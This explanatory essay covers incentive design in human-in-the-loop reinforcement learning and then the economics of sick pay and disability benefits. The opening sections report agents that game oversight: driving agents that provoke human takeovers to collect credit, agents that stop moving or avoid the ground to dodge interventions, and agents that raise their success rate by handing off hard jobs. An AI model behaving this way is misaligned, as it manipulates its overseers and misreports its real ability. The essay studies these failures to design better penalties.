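Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the human drove for a little over a quarter of them. Li and colleagues then tested the agent on 50 road layouts it had not seen, with no human to take over. They also changed parts of the method one at a time:

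| Version | Driving score | Safety violations per test run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 349 | 0.79 | 83% |
| No intervention cost | 85 | 1.07 | 0% |
| Flat cost of 1 per takeover | 23 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Human takes over less often, for longer | 220 | 0.87 | 40% |

The version without the intervention cost steered toward the edge. With a flat cost of 1, the agent stayed at its starting point. Li and colleagues suggest that this happened because people react late. By the time the human takes the wheel, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a flat cost then penalizes the correction. The cosine formula assigns a low cost in that case because the agent and the human are doing much the same thing. The stationary agent had the fewest safety violations of the four versions, so it would have ranked first on safety alone.

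This is the clearest demonstration that crediting an agent with human work can teach it to provoke takeovers, but the experiment was small. Li and colleagues ran the modified versions once each, with one human subject, and the full method three times. Two zeros from single runs are too few to estimate how often such training goes wrong, and a driver who took over earlier or later might have produced a different agent. The table also contains only test results, so the researchers' account of what the agent exploited during training is an interpretation. It is convincing, because an agent that had merely failed to learn would probably not head for the boundary so consistently.

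*HAIM-DRL*, a later driving method where the same behaviour appeared, keeps a penalty for takeovers and adds another for disturbing the traffic behind the car.

### How later methods charge for interventions

*RLIF* (2023) uses a penalty for expert intervention as the only reward signal. The agent gets no reward for the task, so it can't earn credit for work the human does. This suits tasks for which nobody knows how to specify a reward, but it assumes that an agent that avoids interventions is doing the task.

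*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows where that assumption fails. In a simulated moon landing, the supervisor intervened only when the craft was descending too fast near the ground. The agent trained with *RLIF* learned to stay away from the ground, so it triggered no interventions but never landed, much as HACO's parked car had avoided takeovers by not driving.

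Pronovost and colleagues prove that when at least one policy avoids all interventions, a penalty for interventions restricts the agent to such policies but doesn't help it choose among them. Only the best policy remains if the supervisor steps in at every departure from the best action, but many useless policies also remain if the supervisor prevents only one kind of crash.

Pronovost and colleagues' method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from an earlier policy, such as one trained to copy demonstrations. The agent loses 1 point per intervention and loses further points for straying from the earlier policy. Because that policy already attempted to land, the improved agent landed. RIFT depends on the earlier policy containing information about the task that the interventions don't provide. When the researchers deliberately started from a policy trained only to avoid interventions,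 RIFT hardly changed its success rate of nearly 50%. The supervisors in these experiments were programs, which intervene more consistently than people do.

*UniIntervene* (2026), a method for robot arms, keeps the task reward and subtracts a fixed penalty from it for every step on which a human intervenes. A long takeover therefore reduces the reward more than a short one, whereas HACO penalizes only the first step. The per-step penalty is closer to the actual burden on the human, and it gives the agent a reason to avoid trouble that takes a long time to fix.

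Designers also have to decide which of the agent's actions to penalize when a human takes over. *Q-OIL* (2026) examined data on when real people take over from robots. The quality of the robot's latest action, compared with the best one available, was nearly the same whether or not the human stepped in. Recent progress distinguished the two cases much better, because people tended to take over after the robot had stalled or begun to lose ground. Penalizing only the last action would therefore often punish the wrong one. These findings also imply that an agent with something to gain from a takeover may be able to provoke one by dawdling, without doing anything dangerous.

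*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) spreads the penalty for each takeover over several steps before it. The step just before the takeover gets the largest penalty, and earlier steps get progressively smaller ones because they are less certain to have contributed. For example, if the penalty starts at 1 and halves with each step back, the last three actions, counting back from the takeover, get penalties of 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

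Only the first few takeovers in an episode are penalized, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for finishing the task. This is sensible for a robot that is still struggling, but once the agent has reached that limit, further takeovers carry no penalty. If it can still earn the task reward with human help, it again has an incentive to provoke takeovers for the rest of the episode. Iavorskaia and colleagues limit the risk in other ways. Their agent only makes corrections to a fixed policy, and it receives separate penalties for large corrections and failed episodes.

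Penalizing an agent for the specific actions that lead to a stop seems to work better than a constant penalty for being stopped, though not in every task. Tennenholtz and colleagues asked five people to mark where they would have stopped a simulated driver, and trained a model to stop the car in the same way. An agent that ignored the stops scored 4.9 on average, and a constant penalty for being stopped raised this to 7.4. An agent that estimated which actions were annoying the passenger scored 8.3, and 11.8 when it was also penalized for those actions at every step. In the video game Breakout, however, the constant penalty lowered the score from 1.4 to 0.5, and adding a penalty at every step also did worse than using the estimates alone.

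Most of this work measures success and human effort and does not test directly for provocation. Takeovers become less frequent both when an agent becomes more capable and when it stops causing trouble on purpose. Distinguishing these two explanations would require the comparison Li and colleagues made, which removed the penalty and left everything else in place.

### Leaving handed-off tasks out of the score

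An agent can also gain from a hand-off that earns it no credit, if the operator then leaves the task out of its record. Suppose the coding agent gets 100 database jobs. It has a 95% chance of finishing each of 60 routine jobs and a 30% chance of finishing each of 40 awkward ones. If it attempts them all, it finishes 57 + 12 = 69 on average, a success rate of 69%. If it hands off the awkward jobs and the operator counts only the rest, its success rate rises to 95%, even though it is no better at any of the jobs.

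The score would favour handing off the awkward jobs even if the engineers did no better than the agent, though handing them off may well be the right decision. Once those jobs are gone, the score still favours further hand-offs, because dropping any group of jobs with a lower success rate than the rest raises the average. Suppose half of the routine jobs have a 99% chance of success and the other half 91%. Handing off the second half raises the agent's success rate from 95% to 99%.

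Training can follow this path even if the algorithm ignores handed-off jobs. Some methods compare each attempt with an average over all attempts and make above-average behaviour more likely. At first the average is 69%, so attempts at awkward jobs usually score below it, and training discourages them. The agent's only alternative is to hand those jobs off, so it does that more often. As it attempts fewer awkward jobs, the average rises and attempts at the next-hardest jobs start to fall below it. A method that compares each attempt only with others at similar jobs would not have this problem.

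Designers can keep an agent from handing off more and more jobs by counting every job in the score and giving each hand-off a fixed credit. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and a hand-off 0.5, the agent scores best by handing off only the jobs with less than a 50% chance of success. With no credit, it has no reason to hand off anything, and with a credit of 0.97, it would hand off all but the easiest jobs. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that earns partial credit for declining to answer.

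Another safeguard is to test the agent without help. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms with a scheduler that could pass control from the learning policy to either of two automated helpers. One steered the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and the other ran a programmed sequence of movements. The scheduler was penalised for each call to a helper. Even with this penalty, it could give a reliable helper most of the work early on, leaving the policy with little practice. Success with a helper was also weak evidence of what the policy could do alone.

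Lin and colleagues therefore set aside periods in which the scheduler had to leave the policy in control. The policy passed if it made enough progress compared with a demonstration and stayed close to the demonstrated path. A run of passes made the next unassisted period longer, and straying too far made it shorter. Across five tasks, the robots succeeded 89.67% of the time with a human intervention rate of 0.77%, compared with 83.67% and 54.03% for a standard method that relied on a human operator. The 0.77% excludes the scheduler's calls to the automated helpers, which were also hand-offs.

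## Paid sick leave: the effect of pay level and checks

Sick pay is a stopping value that governments have changed for millions of workers at once, much as Li and colleagues changed the penalty for takeovers. The checks on claims are usually weak. In Germany in the 1990s, employees needed a doctor's certificate only from the fourth day of an illness, and a doctor assessing back pain must rely mostly on what the patient reports.

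Working takes effort, so staying at home can be the better choice even when sick pay is lower than the wage. Suppose someone earns 100 a day, has a bad cold, and would give up 30 to avoid a day at work. Going in is then worth 70, so this person stays at home if sick pay is 80 and goes in if it is 60. At either rate, someone with a sniffle who would give up only 10 goes in, and someone with pneumonia who would give up 90 stays at home. Lowering sick pay from 80 to 60 therefore changes the decision only for people who would give up between 20 and 40, and some of them may be healthy and just dislike their job.

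### The German cut and its reversal

Until October 1996, German employers had to pay sick employees their full wage for up to six weeks per illness. The government then lowered the legal minimum to 80%. Ziebarth and Karlsson (2009), in *A Natural Experiment on Sick Pay Cuts, Sickness Absence, and Labor Costs*, compared private-sector employees, who came under the new law, with public-sector employees and apprentices, who were exempt. As a cross-check, they also used the self-employed, who get no sick pay. They compared absences in 1994 and 1995 with those in 1997 and 1998, using a yearly household survey that asked people how many workdays they had missed through illness.

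Absence was falling anyway, so the comparison group matters a great deal. Absence fell from 6.05 to 5.01 days a year among private-sector employees, but it fell nearly as much among exempt employees, from 7.14 to 6.15. After adjusting for age, health, type of job and other differences, Ziebarth and Karlsson attribute a fall of about 0.3 days, or 5%, to the cut. The estimate is a bit fragile, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six in the full sample, and the result is statistically significant only when the 1.5% of people who reported more than 30 days off are excluded.

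Many employees never lost any pay, because unions organised strikes and mass demonstrations and employers in many industries agreed to keep paying the full wage. Nobody counted how many workers this protected, but Ziebarth and Karlsson think it could be as many as half. In eastern Germany, where employers applied the law more strictly, absence fell by about 7.5%, compared with 4% in the west. In a version of the study published a year later, Ziebarth and Karlsson (2010) found effects about twice as large in industries that enforced the cut.

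Construction was one of these industries, because its collective agreement had no clause on sick pay when the law took effect. *The pros and cons of sick pay schemes* (Pichler and Ziebarth, 2017) compares construction with seven industries that kept full pay, using sickness funds' records of doctor-certified absences. The number of these absences per 100 construction workers fell by about 18%.

A new government restored full pay from January 1999. According to *The Effects of Expanding the Generosity of the Statutory Sickness Insurance System*, absence then rose by about 10%, or one day per employee per year.

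An *elasticity* makes these responses comparable. It is the percentage change in leave divided by the percentage change in the replacement rate, so an elasticity of 0.5 means that raising the replacement rate by 10% leads to 5% more leave.

| Reform | Change in replacement rate | Change in leave | Rough elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 cut, all private-sector employees | −20% | −5% (days) | 0.25 |
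| 1999 restoration | +25% | +10% (days) | 0.4 |
| 1996 cut, construction only | −20% | −18% (cases) | 0.9 |

The gap between 0.25 and 0.4 may not mean much, because the first estimate is imprecise and the two studies used different methods. Most of the gap between these figures and the one for construction probably exists because some workers kept full pay. If half of workers did, the average replacement rate fell by only 10% in 1996, and the elasticity doubles to 0.5. The same correction raises the 1999 figure to 0.8.

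Construction workers may also differ from other employees, and the 18% would include the effects of anything else that happened to the building trade in those years. Their pay cut was also milder than it looks, since from July 1997 it applied only to the first three days of each illness. The elasticity seems to be between 0.5 and 1 for workers whose sick pay really changed, and about half that for a law that many employers don't follow.

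Lower-paid employees seem to have responded more. Absence fell by about 13.5% in the poorer half of the sample, while the estimate for the richer half was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Ziebarth and Karlsson offer several explanations but can't choose between them. Poorer workers may have gone to work ill because they couldn't afford to lose the pay, or they may have had duller jobs and been taking more needless absence to begin with. They were also less likely to have an employer who topped up their sick pay.

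### Unannounced visits in Italy

Italian public employees receive their full contractual wage for the first nine months of sick leave, so they lose little by staying home unless somebody checks on them. The social security administration, INPS, sends doctors to their homes without warning, and anyone on sick leave must be home from 9 a.m. to noon and from 3 to 6 p.m. *Friday Morning Fever* (Boeri, di Porto and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that used these visits in the winter of 2017–18, when Boeri was president of INPS.

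The experiment randomised medical certificates rather than people. On each working day, INPS drew a random sample of the certificates then in force, removed those for serious or chronic illness, and put the rest in random order for visits. The doctors worked as usual and did not know about the experiment. The doctors made about 4,200 visits, from a pool of about 60,000 certificates.

A certificate lasting three weeks had many more chances of being drawn than one lasting two days, so the workers who got a visit tended to take a lot of leave. In a raw comparison, visited workers took more leave afterwards than unvisited workers. Boeri and colleagues therefore adjusted for how long each worker was on leave during the experiment and in the six months before it. After this adjustment, a visit reduced leave over the next 16 months by 5.5 days, or 12% of the 47 days that unvisited workers took.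 The result is strong evidence, but it depends on the adjustment as well as on the random draw.

In about one visit in five, the doctor found the worker fit for duty or away from home without a good reason. On 22 December, the last Friday before Christmas, the share was over 40%. Workers who failed the check took 10.2 fewer days of leave over the following 16 months, and those whose illness the doctor confirmed took 4.3 fewer.

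*Deterrence* here means that a visit discouraged later claims, apart from any effect on the claim being inspected. Italian law sets no fixed penalty for workers found irregularly absent. INPS informs the employer, who can do nothing, dismiss the worker, or choose something in between, although dismissals are extremely rare. These workers did earn about 2% less over the next year, perhaps because their managers gave them less overtime. A visit probably makes workers think they are more likely to be caught, and those who fail the inspection also learn something about the penalty. Boeri and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have been a stronger deterrent because workers didn't know it in advance.

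Four fifths of the visits confirmed the illness, and 0.8 × 4.3 is about 3.4, so more than 60% of the average drop of 5.5 days came from people whom a doctor had found to be ill. The whole reduction therefore shouldn't be treated as prevented fraud. Some of these people may have exaggerated on other occasions and stopped doing so. Others may have gone to work when they should have stayed in bed, and the data on days of leave cannot separate the two.

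Boeri and colleagues looked for signs that visits drove people back to work too early. About 40% of unvisited workers sent in another certificate before the current one ran out or within three days afterwards. The rate was about 4 percentage points higher among workers whose illness the doctor confirmed. They take this to mean that these workers allowed themselves time to recover fully. This is reassuring about the inspected illness, but it doesn't cover the following 16 months, when most of the reduction took place.

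The figure of 10.2 days is less reliable than the average of 5.5, because it compares workers who failed an inspection with everyone who had no visit, including those who were really ill. A better comparison would be with irregular absentees who had no visit, but they can't be identified. Boeri and colleagues therefore assumed that visits have no effect on people who are really ill, which gives a reduction of 25 days. That is probably too high, because people with confirmed illnesses also took less leave.

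The visits paid for themselves easily. Each one required at most €50 and saved about €448 in sick pay.

### When the certificate is due

A check can reduce leave even if it hardly ever leads to a refusal. In Sweden in 1988, people on sick leave had to provide a doctor's certificate by the eighth day, and the insurance offices very rarely rejected one. Sick pay was 90% of the wage, and many workers had a top-up that brought it close to 100%.

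Hesselius, Johansson and Larsson (2005), in *Monitoring sickness insurance claimants*, studied what happened when the city of Gothenburg and the rural county of Jämtland relaxed this rule for half of their population. About 300,000 insured people took part. Those born on odd dates had to produce a certificate by day 8 as usual, while those born on even dates had until day 15. The insurance offices expected to save money because they thought people would make fewer unnecessary trips to the doctor, doctors would no longer sign them off for longer than they needed, and patients who took time to recover would be less likely to fall ill again.

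Instead, the average absence grew by 6.6%, from 11.86 days to 12.64. People with the early deadline tended to return to work after seven days, just before they needed a certificate, and those with the late deadline after fourteen. The late deadline applied to people born on even dates, who had no medical reason to be ill for a week longer, so the deadline must have influenced when they went back.

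Hesselius and colleagues estimate that the extra week had the same effect as raising sick pay by about 6%. Across Gothenburg over the half-year, the extra week would have added about 29 million kronor in sick pay and saved about 5 million in doctors' visits. They calculate that moving the deadline forward to the third day would reduce time on sick leave by 9.4%, but this extrapolates well beyond any deadline tried.

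Because the offices accepted almost every certificate, the check must have worked mainly because people wanted to avoid getting one. Some had recovered and didn't want to face a doctor. Others may still have been ill but found an appointment more trouble than a day at work, as Hesselius and colleagues acknowledge. If the early deadline had often driven people back to work before they were well, those with the later deadline should have had fewer repeat absences, but both groups went on sick leave about equally often. This counts against early certificates having done widespread harm, though repeat absences wouldn't show whether people worked through an illness without taking more leave.

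The effect also varied widely between people. Yakymovych (2024), in *Medical certificates and sickness absence*, reanalysed the same experiment with a machine-learning method that searches for the groups most affected by a treatment. The analysis used 56 characteristics of each worker and excluded absences shorter than four days or longer than three weeks. The later deadline added 2.04 days to absences in the most sensitive quarter of workers and 0.42 days in the least sensitive. Sensitive workers tended to have taken a lot of sick leave before, to have low incomes and little education, and to be men. Their colleagues also took more sick leave than average.

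This suggests that an insurer could check selectively. If the offices had relaxed the rule for the least sensitive half of workers instead of a random half, absence would have risen by only about half as much. Choosing workers only by their past leave would still have avoided about a quarter of the increase. But people in poor health are also likely to have long records of sick leave, so this policy would send many chronically ill people to the doctor more often, along with the people who were taking leave they didn't need.

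*Skipping the doctor* (2021), by contrast, examines a Norwegian municipality that let its employees certify their own sickness. Yakymovych reports that absence did not rise. However, the employees had to call their manager directly and take part in a counselling programme run by the employer, so the municipality had replaced one check with another. Some people may find a conversation with their boss harder to get through than a doctor's appointment. Other evidence is scarce. Cochrane, which reviews medical research, found only five studies of self-certification from 1969 to 2014, including the Swedish experiment.

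Some governments also leave the first day or days of an illness unpaid. Sweden has done this for the first day since 1993. Yakymovych cites earlier research from Sweden and Germany in which lower replacement rates and an unpaid first day reduced absence. An unpaid day is cheap to administer because it requires no doctor and no judgement about who is ill, but workers who are ill lose the same day's wages as those who are not.

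### Going to work ill

Less sick leave is an improvement only if the people who come back are fit to work. Pichler and Ziebarth distinguish two responses to more generous sick pay. Some people with non-contagious complaints, such as a mild backache, stay at home when they could have worked. Some people with flu also stay at home when they would otherwise have come in and infected others. Pichler and Ziebarth call working while infectious *contagious presenteeism*. An employer would want to send infectious workers home, but usually can't tell who they are.

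To detect it, they compared absence for the two types of illness after Germany's cut in sick pay. Suppose that 100 workers are off with bad backs and 100 with infections, and that lower sick pay sends 30 of each back to work. Absence for bad backs falls by 30. If the 30 with infections infect 22 colleagues, who then stay at home, absence for infections falls by only 8. The difference between the two falls, 22, is the number of new infections.

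In construction, cases of back pain and similar complaints fell by about 30%, and infectious diseases by about 8%. The calculation assumes that the cut in sick pay sends back the same share of workers with each type of illness, which Pichler and Ziebarth call a strong assumption. Back pain is hard for a doctor to verify, and many people can work through it. If needless absence was more common among people reporting back pain, the same gap would appear without any extra infections. The German figures are therefore good evidence that leave responds to pay, but only weak evidence about contagion.

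Their American evidence doesn't depend on this assumption. From 2007, several US cities began requiring employers to provide paid sick leave. Employees typically earned one hour of leave for every 30 or 40 hours worked, up to three to nine days a year in most cities. Employers could not ask for a doctor's note. Pichler and Ziebarth compared eight of these cities with others that had no such law, using weekly estimates of flu-like illness from 2003 to 2015. The illness rate fell by about 6% after the laws took effect. When they repeated the analysis as if other cities in the same states had passed the laws, they found no significant change.

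About a fifth of the population gained sick leave through these laws, and Pichler and Ziebarth calculate that a city of a million people would avoid about 3,000 cases of flu-like illness a year. The main weakness is the data from Google Flu, which estimated illness from internet searches and at one point greatly overestimated it. Pichler and Ziebarth compared the data with official regional figures and found that the errors were unrelated to the timing of the laws. The size of the effect is still uncertain because the estimate relies on only eight cities with these laws, some of which had them for little more than a year.

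Much of the difference between the two countries probably comes from how much sick pay workers had to begin with. An American worker without sick pay loses a full day's wage by staying at home, so some very ill people come to work. A German worker on full sick pay loses almost nothing by staying at home, and a cut to 80% mainly affects those who are only slightly ill or not ill at all. Pichler and Ziebarth conclude that in Germany the drop in absence among workers who weren't contagious clearly outweighed the extra infections.

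Even so, a cut from a generous level can do harm. In *Sick Leave Cuts and (Unhealthy) Returns to Work*, Marie and Vall Castello (2023) studied a large cut in sick pay for public-sector workers in Spain, using private-sector workers as the comparison group. Public employees took sick leave much less often, but each absence lasted longer, which offset most of the reduction in sick days, though the total still fell. A larger proportion of those who returned to work relapsed, and workplace accidents rose sharply.

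Marie and Vall Castello conclude that some people had gone back to work too early. The relapses are clearer evidence of this than the accidents, because benefits for work accidents were not cut, which gave an employee with a strained back a new reason to report that it happened at work. Whether the additional accidents happened at work or were only reported that way, leave under the accident scheme offset almost two fifths of the estimated reduction in absence. An insurer that looked only at ordinary sick leave would have overestimated the cut's effect on absence.

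Across these countries, people took more sick leave when it paid better, and usually less when somebody checked sooner or more closely. Lower pay also led some people to work while ill. The example of the worker earning 100 a day explains both effects of pay. If sick pay falls from 80 to 60, everyone who would give up between 20 and 40 to stay at home comes to work instead, whether they have a fever or just find the job dull. Telling these people apart requires evidence about their health, so disability benefits, which can last for decades, depend much more on a medical test.

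## Disability benefits: the effect of admission tests

Disability insurance pays people who cannot work because of a lasting illness or injury, usually until they die or reach pension age. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) reports that, of the people who left the United States programme in 2009, 35% had died, 54% had moved to an old-age pension, and only 8% left because they no longer qualified.

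The average American disability benefit in 2010 was $1,129 a month, or about $200,000 over 15 years, so the stopping value is far larger than a week of sick pay.

### Why an untested benefit has to be low

To see what a medical test achieves, imagine an insurer that has none. In the theory that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1978, the insurer cannot observe who is able to work, and it sets benefits so that an able worker does not gain by claiming to be disabled. Let *w* be a worker's income after tax, *b* the benefit, *e* the effort or discomfort of working, and *u* the satisfaction a person gets from an income. In its simplest form, the constraint is:

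*u*(*w*) − *e* ≥ *u*(*b*)

Suppose satisfaction is the square root of income, so extra money matters less to people who already have plenty. Four of five people can work. Each worker produces 116 a day, and working lowers their satisfaction by 2 units.

If the insurer could see who was disabled, it would do the most good by giving all five people 92.8. But without that knowledge the scheme collapses, because an able person would get 9.6 − 2 = 7.6 from working and 9.6 from claiming. The best the insurer can do is tax each worker 16, which leaves them 100, and pay the disabled person 64. An able person then gets 10 − 2 = 8 from working and 8 from claiming, and has no reason to claim. (Utility indifference aims for the same balance in an artificial agent.)

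The disabled person ends up with 64 instead of 92.8, although nobody has cheated. The more unpleasant the work, the lower the benefit has to be. If the unpleasantness were 3 units instead of 2, the benefit would have to drop to about 51.

A test allows the insurer to pay more. Haller, Staubli and Zweimüller (2024), in *Designing Disability Insurance Reforms*, model a worker who weighs the chance of an award against the burden of applying, such as medical examinations and paperwork. If *a* is the chance of an award and *k* is the burden, a worker who would go back to work after a refusal applies when:

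*a* × (*u*(*b*) − *u*(*w*) + *e*) > *k*

If an award is certain and applying carries no burden, the first constraint fails in this case. If the after-tax wage stays at 100 and the benefit rises to 81, an able worker would gain 9 − 8 = 1 from an award. If the test accepts such workers one time in five, applying is worth only 0.2 to them, which is less than a burden of 0.3, so they stay at work. For a worker with a spinal injury, working lowers utility by 5 units, so an award is worth 9 − 5 = 4. If the test accepts this worker four times in five, applying is worth 3.2, well above the burden.

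However, the injured worker is slightly worse off on average. The average outcome is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 − 0.3 = 7.9, compared with 8 under an untested benefit of 64. If the test wrongly refused such workers one time in ten instead of one in five, the average would be 8.3. So a test can justify a higher benefit and still leave disabled people worse off if it turns away too many of them.

### How officials examine a claim

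The American programme, Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), covers people who cannot do "substantial gainful activity" because of a condition that should last at least a year or end in death. In 2013, earning more than $1,040 a month counted as substantial. Maestas and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The local office rejects anyone who is earning more than the limit.
2. A disability examiner rejects people whose condition is clearly minor or temporary.
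3. The examiner accepts people with certain conditions that count as severe enough by themselves.
4. The examiner rejects anyone who could still do one of their past jobs.
5. The examiner rejects anyone who could do some other job, given their age, education and experience, and accepts the rest.

The last two steps leave a lot to judgement. Examiners have no medical training, although they can consult a doctor or psychologist. The most common complaints, which are back and joint problems and mental disorders, are hard to verify.

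Examiners accept about a third of applicants at first. Refused applicants can appeal, eventually to a judge, and nearly two thirds of all applicants get the benefit within six years. In 2006 an initial decision took 131 days on average, and a case that reached a judge took 811 days in total. Applicants have to keep their earnings below the limit while they wait, so applying can mean giving up a normal wage for more than two years with no guarantee of a benefit.

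### Lenient and strict examiners

Refused applicants for disability benefits work more than accepted ones, but they may also be healthier, so comparing the two groups doesn't show how many recipients would work without benefits. Maestas and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences between the examiners who decide cases in state offices. A computer generally gave each new case to the next available examiner. The strictest 1% of examiners accepted no more than 17% of their cases, while the most lenient 1% accepted at least 64%, so two people with equally bad backs could get different decisions by chance.

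The study covered about 2.2 million applications from 2005 and 2006, handled by about 8,700 examiners. For each applicant, the researchers calculated how often the assigned examiner accepted other applicants. They then compared applicants within the same office, adjusting for type of illness because some offices considered it when assigning cases.

Among applicants from 2005, an examiner with a 10-point higher acceptance rate raised the chance of eventually getting the benefit by about 2.04 percentage points and lowered the chance of being in work two years later by about 0.57 points. If the examiner affects employment only through the award, receiving the benefit lowers the chance of being in work by 0.57/2.04, or about 28 percentage points.

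This estimate applies to the 23% of applicants whose final result depended on which examiner they got. Another 57% would have received the benefit sooner or later whoever examined them, and 20% never would have. Chance decided who in the 23% got the benefit, so comparing those who did with those who didn't shows the effect of the incentive. These are also the people a moderately stricter or looser test would affect. They were more likely than other applicants to have a mental disorder or low past earnings.

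Even within this group, the effect ranged from about 50 points for people with the least severe conditions to zero for those with the most severe. This fits the model, in which a benefit can draw people out of work only if they would otherwise have worked. Many borderline applicants could do some work, but few could have matched their earlier earnings. Without the benefit, they would have earned on average about $3,800 to $4,600 more a year, bringing their earnings to between a quarter and a half of what they had been.

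For the 2005 applicants, the effect on employment shrank to 16 points after four years. Refused applicants may have found jobs and then been too ill to keep them. The long appeals also affect the estimate, since time out of work makes it harder to find a job. When Maestas and colleagues roughly corrected for this, the two-year effect rose from 28 points to 35 or 36.

A refused applicant who finds a job was not necessarily faking, because the job may be part-time or painful. Maestas and colleagues measured employment and earnings, not whether applicants exaggerated their symptoms. They could have found the same 28-point effect if every applicant had described their health honestly, so the result is evidence of moral hazard but not of deceit.

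### How often the test gets it wrong

The examiners' disagreements also show how unreliable the test is. If two examiners would decide the same case differently, at least one must be wrong by any common standard. The first decision depended on the choice of examiner in 60% of cases. After appeals, the final result depended on it in 23%. These figures compare the strictest and most lenient examiners. Most examiners are close to the average, so giving everyone an average examiner would have changed the final result for only about 2% of applicants.

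Disagreement between examiners doesn't show which one was wrong, so counting false acceptances and false refusals requires separate evidence of who is really disabled. Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Disability Insurance*, matched people's survey answers to official records of their claims and found that false refusals were widespread. Among people with a disability that limited their work, women were 12.8 percentage points more likely than men to be refused, after allowing for health conditions, occupation and other differences, because officials judged the women to have more remaining capacity for work. People may misjudge or overstate their own disabilities in surveys, but that would not easily explain such a large gap between men and women with similar conditions.

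An obvious response to false acceptances is to raise the standard of proof. The table shows the effect in a made-up case where applicants get a severity score. Disabled applicants are equally likely to score anywhere from 40 to 100, and able applicants score from 0 to 60.

| Pass mark | Disabled applicants refused | Able applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 33% |
| 50 | 17% | 17% |
| 60 | 33% | 0% |

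No pass mark eliminates both errors, because the scores of disabled and able applicants overlap. Whether raising the mark from 50 to 60 is an even exchange depends on what share of applicants are disabled. If 90 of every 100 are, the higher mark refuses 15 more disabled people and fewer than two more able ones.

The two errors also do different amounts of harm. Accepting an applicant who could have worked costs the insurer money, while a refused applicant who can't work may have very little to live on. Low and Pistaferri (2015), in *Disability Insurance and the Dynamics of the Incentive Insurance Trade-Off*, estimated a model from data on Americans' health, wages, spending and benefits. They found that the programme often refused disabled applicants and accepted some healthy ones. In their model, a less strict programme made people better off overall, even though it weakened the incentive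 to work.

### A stricter test or a lower benefit

The table assumes that the same people apply whatever the pass mark, but a stricter test also discourages applications. De Jong, Lindeboom and van der Klaauw (2011), in *Screening disability insurance applications*, report a large Dutch trial. In two of the country's 26 regions, the disability insurance administration told its caseworkers to screen applications more strictly. Long-term sickness absence and applications for disability insurance fell. Some people went back to work while still on sick leave, and others seem to have decided not to apply. Because only two regions received the new instructions, some of the difference could reflect local conditions.

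Austria has tried both a stricter test and lower benefits, and Haller and colleagues compared the results. Younger applicants qualify only if they have lost at least half of their earning capacity in any reasonable occupation. Applicants above a certain age need only have lost it in an occupation similar to their own. An older bricklayer with a bad back can therefore qualify even if he could do a desk job. In 2013 the government raised the age for this easier test from 57 to 58, and later to 59 and 60.

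Haller and colleagues measured the effect of the first step by comparing men who could take the easier test at 57 with slightly younger men who had to wait until 58. Averaged over ages 57 to 61, the share of men on disability benefits fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 18.6%. Employment rose by 1.9 points, and the share on unemployment or sickness benefits rose by 0.9 points. Men with too little work experience to qualify for the easier test showed no significant change, which suggests that the new rule caused these effects. For each man, the government spent €885 a year less on disability benefits, collected €263 more in tax, and spent €172 more on other benefits, for a net gain of €976.

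The stricter rule mostly discouraged people who were better able to work. About 7% of the men would have applied at 57 under either rule, and another 1.4% would have applied only under the easier rule. The second group was healthier and more likely to have a job. The model predicts this because people with milder conditions have less to gain from an award and less chance of getting one.

The evidence on benefit levels comes from a 2003 Austrian pension reform that changed the benefit formula, which affected some workers much more than others. Among men aged 57 to 60, a 1% lower benefit reduced applications by about 0.64%, a response similar to that of German workers when their sick pay changed. But the lower benefit had no measurable effect on employment. The men who no longer moved onto disability benefits mostly stayed on unemployment or sickness benefits.

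Both reforms saved more than they would have if the same number of people had applied. For each euro saved by paying existing claimants less, the benefit cut saved about 40 cents more from people who no longer claimed. For each euro saved by refusing people who still applied, the stricter test saved another €1 to €1.50 from people who did not apply.

Haller and colleagues also estimated the hardship each reform caused. They inferred it from how much claimants' spouses worked, reasoning that a household in greater need relies more on the spouse's earnings. By this measure, saving a euro by refusing people under the stricter test caused 9% to 50% as much hardship as saving a euro by cutting benefits. A benefit cut affects everyone, including the most disabled, while the stricter test mainly affected people near the borderline, who seemed to need the money less.

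Haller and colleagues conclude that if Austria wants a smaller programme, it should tighten the test before it cuts the benefit. Their estimate of the savings is fairly secure because it is based on records for a large part of the male workforce. Their ranking by hardship is less secure because it depends on inferring a household's need from a spouse's earnings. The conclusion also does not apply everywhere. In an earlier version of the study, they applied the same method to the United States and found that a looser test and higher benefits would both make people better off. Austria's programme was already generous, with benefits of around 70% of previous net earnings and an easier test for older workers.

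When a stricter test keeps people off disability benefits, not all of them go to work. *Tightening the purse strings* examines an earlier Austrian reform that also made it harder for older men to qualify. The share of men on disability benefits fell by 5 to 5.7 percentage points, but employment rose by only 1.4 to 2.7 points, and more men received unemployment and sickness benefits. Some of these men had moved to another benefit, like the Spanish employees who reported more workplace accidents after their sick pay fell.

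### When applying gets harder

Governments can also reduce claims by making it harder to apply, with longer forms, longer queues or fewer offices. Economists have a reasonable argument for this. Someone who could earn a good wage loses more by spending days on an application, so a time-consuming process should deter people who can work and leave the benefit to those who need it. Deshpande and Li trace the argument to Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982).

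The argument fails if the people in greatest need find the process hardest. In the earlier example, applying was worth 3.2 units to the worker with the spinal injury, who faced a burden of only 0.3. Suppose the pain also makes it hard for this worker to concentrate, which raises the burden of the forms and phone calls to 3.5. The worker then gives up, despite a four-in-five chance of success. Deshpande and Li show that the model behind the original argument can give the opposite result if the burden is mental effort instead of time.

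Deshpande and Li (2019) tested this in *Who Is Screened Out?* using closures of the Social Security offices that help Americans apply. After an office closed, applications in the surrounding area fell by 10%, but the number of disability recipients fell by 16%. If the closures had mainly put off people with weak claims, recipients should have fallen by a smaller percentage than applications.

Suppose that 100 people used to apply in an area and 50 succeeded. After the closure, 90 apply and 42 succeed, which is 3 fewer than the 45 expected at the old success rate. Either the people who gave up had better claims than average, or the people who carried on did worse without help from the office. If the whole difference came from those who gave up, 8 of those 10 people would have succeeded, compared with half of all applicants before the closure.

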